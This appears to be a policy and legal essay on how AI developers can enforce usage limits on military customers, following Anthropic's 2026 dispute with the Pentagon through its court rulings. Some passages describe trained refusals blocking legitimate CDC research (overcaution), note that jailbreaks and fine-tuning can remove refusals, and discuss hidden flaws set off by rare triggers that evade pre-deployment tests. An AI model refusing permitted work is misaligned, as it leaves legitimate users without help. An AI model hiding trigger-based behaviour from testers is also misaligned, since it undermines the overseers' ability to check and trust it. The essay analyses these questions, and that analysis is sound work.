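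The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes users accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the safeguards hardly exist. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic can read neither the scores nor the prompts. Lin described the usage policy for the Pentagon's work as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

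After Anthropic supplies the model to the department or a contractor, it has no further part in the deployment and can't open, change or shut down the installed copy. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), a reposted WIRED report, quotes Ramasamy as writing that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff can't log into a Pentagon system during an operation.

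Michael had first told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk in new versions. The government's lawyers then said that real-time access was not the department's true concern.

The concern about new versions has some substance. Anthropic can't patch Claude as a software firm patches a program, so it trains a new model to replace the old one and can teach the new one to behave differently. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington answered the "kill switch" argument by holding that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", since a model that nobody replaces soon falls behind.

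But this gives a supplier a poor way to enforce its rules. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new Claude model before they approve it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests. If a new version refused to help plan strikes, testers would probably notice, and the department could keep the old one while it looked for another supplier. Tests are less likely to catch behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off, the kind of hidden flaw that worries Khlaaf and colleagues. But an honest supplier enforcing a published rule has no reason to hide a refusal behind such a trigger.

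Anthropic's defence in court therefore also weakens its case for setting limits. To prove that it couldn't sabotage an operation, the company showed that it couldn't see or stop anything on the network, including the two uses it forbids. Access that lets a supplier block a forbidden request would also let it block an urgent lawful one, so the army has reason to fear the control that would make the rules enforceable. Before the dispute, the supplier set rules but had no access to the network, and the army promised to follow them. Both sides accepted this arrangement, which is close to how the Biological Weapons Convention works.

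### Weights that anyone can download

Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had used Meta's Llama to build a chatbot called ChatBIT. They tuned it for conversation and question-answering on military subjects, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and intended it to help gather and process intelligence. Meta replied that any use of its models by China's army was unauthorised and broke its policy, and added that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own.

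ChatBIT became publicly known because its makers published a paper, and Meta had no part in the discovery. A unit that wanted to keep such a system secret would not publish. Meta also could not withdraw the model, since the researchers already had the file. In principle it could sue for breach of the licence, but it is hard to imagine a court making the Chinese army delete its copy.

Reuters' account doesn't show that ChatBIT was good or that soldiers ever used it. As evidence about enforcement, though, it is hard to dispute.

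Khlaaf and colleagues think that model extraction makes debates over publishing weights futile. They may be right about keeping capabilities from a determined enemy, but their argument is less convincing about enforcing a policy. A company that keeps its weights and hosts the model can at least close an account, as Microsoft did, while Meta could not because it had published its weights.

### Remedies after the event

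Where technical controls fail, a supplier can fall back on its contract. Tillipman explains that a contract protects a supplier less against a government than against another company, because in an ordinary federal contract the government can end the deal whenever it likes and order changes to the work. In a dispute, the contractor usually has to keep working while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, and if it wins, it usually gets money.

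Suppose the supplier learns in March that the army is using the summariser to compile files on Americans. It files a claim and goes on providing the service, and two years later a judge agrees that the army broke the contract. The supplier would then have to show what it had lost, which may be nothing, since the army paid its bills. The people in the files did lose something, but they generally couldn't claim under a contract they didn't sign.

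Even this process may not be available. The Contract Disputes Act doesn't cover "other transaction" agreements like the one Anthropic signed in July 2025, so a supplier with such an agreement has only the dispute procedure it negotiated. OpenAI has called its deal both an agreement and a contract without saying which legal form it takes. If the model reaches the army through an integrator, the developer's rights may depend on its commercial agreement with that firm, and its agreement with the government may not cover the use.

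The only strong remedy left to a supplier is to end the contract, which OpenAI says it could do if the government broke the terms. But Tillipman's criticism of termination implies that it is a blunt remedy. A company that ended its contract to stop a single surveillance project would also take the summariser away from army doctors.

The supplier may not be able to withdraw its model at all. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. On an isolated network, the army would already have a copy, so the supplier could declare the licence over but somebody in the army would have to delete the file.

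OpenAI's safety stack should make such disputes rarer by blocking forbidden requests. But OpenAI has agreed that the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes. Tillipman asks which promise prevails if the filters block something the Pentagon considers lawful, and the published extracts don't settle this. She expects the Pentagon to put lawful use first because she reads Hegseth's January memo as covering filters too.

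Altman's remarks to his staff suggest that he expects to rely on bargaining. He said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That is a reasonable hope while OpenAI has something the Pentagon can't easily get elsewhere, but seven companies have now signed up for the Pentagon's classified networks, so it can more easily send a blocked request to a different model.

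### Refusals trained into the model

A developer can build some protection into a model by training it to decline certain requests. The model can then refuse them at the moment of use, without a connection to the developer or a lawsuit. This training is the only one of Anthropic's three layers that can still stop a request on an isolated network.

A 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, shows that such refusals work but can also block legitimate requests. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of what it asked. Disease specialists have good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, but the model could not verify who was asking. Anthropic and its partners then arranged for the agency to use the model in a way that suited its work. Nobody suggested malice, but the government later brought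 up the incident repeatedly in court.

A model can refuse only what it recognises, so refusals share the classifier's weakness. An integrator can unintentionally make this worse. If Maven sends the model one report at a time to summarise, no single request reveals that another part of the system is assembling a target list. Users can also get around refusals with jailbreaks, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away with modest fine-tuning.

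An army can also test a model for refusals before accepting it, ask for a version without them, and decline to buy a model that refuses its orders. Such demands partly led to Claude Gov, because national security customers need a model that will discuss things the commercial one avoids. A supplier could hide a refusal and hope that testers miss it, but soldiers might then discover it in combat, as Michael fears. Suppliers should disclose refusals, but they can then keep them in the model only if the customer agrees.

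At the May hearing in Anthropic's appeal, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Any unpredictable model carries that risk, but a refusal that the supplier has documented and the army has tested is one of the more predictable things a model does.

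Trained refusals probably suit a ban on autonomous weapons better than a ban on surveillance. A model that steers a drone has to receive the sensor readings and issue the command to fire, so its own inputs and outputs show the forbidden act. Mass surveillance can require only short, accurate summaries of the kind a hospital might also request. Even with weapons, a model can't easily distinguish a real attack from a realistic exercise. If it refuses both, the army can't train with it, and if it accepts exercises, an operator can describe a real attack as an exercise.

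## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

After Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon turned to other AI companies in February 2026, as any customer who dislikes a supplier's limits can. It also declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in California ruled for the company in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September.

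### From negotiation to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, according to an August ruling by Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

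In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. From December, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses. According to Lin, nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute had reached the press.

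Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the Pentagon needs it.

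Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for those that relied on it. Hegseth then ordered the designation in his own post and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the order designating the company a supply-chain risk a day later. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

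### Civilian agencies lose Claude

Trump's order affected agencies that were not involved in the dispute. The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on a platform it runs for other agencies. The Treasury and the State Department dropped the company, the health department announced that it would disable Claude, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. One of Anthropic's commercial partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

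If a veterans' hospital had been using the document summariser for patient records, it would have lost the tool because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about surveillance and weapons, although neither objected to medical summaries. Most proposals for separating civilian from military use try to keep civilian technology from the army, but in this case a military dispute took a technology away from civilian users.

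The measures also worried private business customers, and Anthropic told the court that more than a hundred had asked about them. It estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose at least half of its revenue from Pentagon-related customers and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had already blocked the measures on 26 March.

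### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and each led to a different court.

The older law, passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command forces. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it. Anthropic challenged its designation under this law, along with the two social media orders, in the federal trial court in California.

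The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product in order to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. Anna Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a supplier excluded under this law can petition the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) within 60 days. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

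The Pentagon confirmed its designation under the 2018 law on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition as a precaution (Foretek, 2026), and the court joined it to the first. When Lin later ruled against the Pentagon, its lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that her decision did not help Anthropic there, because the two designations had different legal bases, scopes and procedures (MLex, 2026). That is legally correct, although Hegseth made both designations on the same day over the same dispute.

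### The California ruling

Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment, a company making this claim must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Much of the evidence came from Michael's risk assessment. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on restrictions beyond those in the law, and grew further when it asked for what he called an approval role in operations. He then complained that the company had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin read this and the posts by Trump and Hegseth as direct evidence that officials were reacting to Anthropic's public statements.

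The government answered that it was reacting to the refusal and would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, because he had threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted his terms.

But the government's lawyers undercut the argument by saying that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If that was the real fear, signing on 27 February would not have removed it. It would also be strange for Michael to be "very close" to a contract with a company he suspected of future sabotage. Lin concluded that officials had pursued a deal privately while seeking to punish Anthropic publicly.

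The breadth of the measures is even harder to explain as a response to the refusal. A dispute over military contract terms might justify removing Claude from military systems, but not from the Treasury. The government's lawyers did not defend Hegseth's order barring defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and they conceded that no statute allowed it.

Lin also found that the designation did not meet the requirements of the 2010 law. She thought Congress had been concerned with covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a system, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and tell Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence,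 but Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote it.

The Pentagon acted without giving Anthropic a chance to respond, and Lin held that this violated due process. With that chance, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that the company could disable Claude during an operation.

The government's later conduct also made its stated fear of secret sabotage less believable. In April Anthropic offered selected organisations its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. White House officials discussed collaborating on it, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. An agency that feared sabotage by Anthropic would be unlikely to choose the company's newest model for cybersecurity.

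The ruling did not give Anthropic everything it asked for. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies on one claim because they had taken only interim steps. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

The government had appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the decision in Washington.

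### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, although it agreed to hear the case quickly. The United States was fighting Iran at the time. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement in wartime.

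At the hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust. She warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" and said the Pentagon had used the designation because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a department can decline to buy a model it doesn't trust. Bloomberg Government reports that he contrasted this with a designation the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries.

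The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a risk that the 2018 law covers, according to Bot Mutiny.

The main legal question was whether a supplier has to intend harm, and the majority held that it doesn't. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, sets out the majority's definitions. To "manipulate" a product is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" is "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, Anthropic's reasons for its actions don't matter.

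Suppose the army asks the summariser to compile files on Americans, which the army's lawyers have concluded is legal, but the supplier has trained the model to refuse. Under the majority's reading, the supplier has manipulated the product to deny a function, because it has controlled how the product operates and declined to allow a use. That reading applies even if the supplier published the restriction years earlier and the army signed a contract containing it.

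There is a reasonable textual argument for this reading. Congress could have required hostility throughout the definition, but it put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs and wrote "any person" where the 2010 law has "an adversary".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that because "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, it should cover the same kind of conduct. Drawing also on the law's legislative history, she concluded that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, the law did not apply to Anthropic because the company had stated its restrictions openly.

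Her reading fits the purpose of the law better, and she identified a serious consequence of the majority's reading. Under that reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Any effective usage limit that the Pentagon objects to could then meet the definition.

The word "able" gives suppliers a bad incentive, because the better a supplier can enforce its limits, the more clearly it fits the majority's definition of a risk. A company that runs filters on its own servers, as OpenAI does, can block a request immediately, while one that writes a limit into its contract but cannot enforce it has little power to deny anything.

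The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims, attributing the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms rather than to its speech (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Lin had reached the opposite conclusion a month earlier from much the same events. The D.C. Circuit said courts owe the Pentagon more deference on national security. Lin accepted that principle but thought deference could not make up for the lack of evidence that Anthropic might commit sabotage.

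She was also judging broader measures. Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity look much more like punishment than an order to remove one product from military systems does. The two rulings' results are therefore easier to reconcile than their reasoning.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also said Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to reply that Congress required.

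Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they make a rehearing more likely than it would be for an ordinary petition. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

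Congress could end the dispute more directly, but Axios described it as stalled on military AI when Google signed its Pentagon agreement in April. Two kinds of bill would help. One would limit what the armed forces may do with AI, for example by requiring a warrant before they analyse purchased data on Americans. The other would amend the 2018 law so that an agency could exclude a supplier on these grounds only if the supplier had acted deceptively or with hostile intent. The second may be easier to pass because it would let companies bargain over limits without Congress having to decide which limits are right. Either would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

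### The withdrawal order of June 2026

While both cases were pending, the government showed that it could also restrict products Anthropic sold to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on 1 July. The order arose from the jailbreak and was separate from the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

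Export controls normally apply at the border, but this order also affected American customers. An American hospital that ran its summariser on Fable 5 would have lost the model for 19 days, even though it had exported nothing and had no military customers.

Earlier that month, Trump had called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. His order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the government also persuaded OpenAI to limit the initial release of a new model. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

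A company that refuses military terms risks more than its military contracts, because the same government controls whether it can sell its newest products to everyone else. Even if officials never use that power as punishment, a company negotiating with the Pentagon has reason to consider it.

### What a supplier may refuse

Neither court disputed that Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, or that the Pentagon could then stop buying Claude. The cases were about the other actions the government took.

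| Measure | Legal basis | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude | No statute | Lin barred the agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Lin held it unlawful |
| Exclusion from contracts for national security systems | 2010 law | Lin held it unlawful |
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | 2018 law | D.C. Circuit upheld it, with a request for rehearing pending |

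The last row matters most for Anthropic's military business, because the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law even while the 2010 designation is void. Anthropic thinks it would have been enough for the Pentagon not to buy Claude. The government's best reply is that this would not keep Claude out of products the Pentagon buys from other companies, which is a real gap because Claude reached the armed forces largely through partners such as Palantir. Lin answered that Michael's assessment never mentioned this gap and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict some subcontractors. The Pentagon could also have written the exclusion into its contracts with those partners without calling Anthropic a security risk.

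The label affects customers who have nothing to do with the Pentagon. Banks and hospitals may hesitate to rely on a company that the government has officially called a danger to national security. The trade associations told Lin that members had already lost contracts and frozen partnerships, and that firms using Claude in their own products did not know which rules applied to them.

Anthropic could absorb this better than most companies because it had ample funding and many private customers, and it won an injunction within a month. A smaller supplier that depended on defence contracts might go out of business before any court ruled. Under the D.C. Circuit's decision, such a supplier may still insist on a limit, but the Pentagon could then exclude its product from military systems and from the work of every contractor that uses it there, without showing that the supplier meant any harm.
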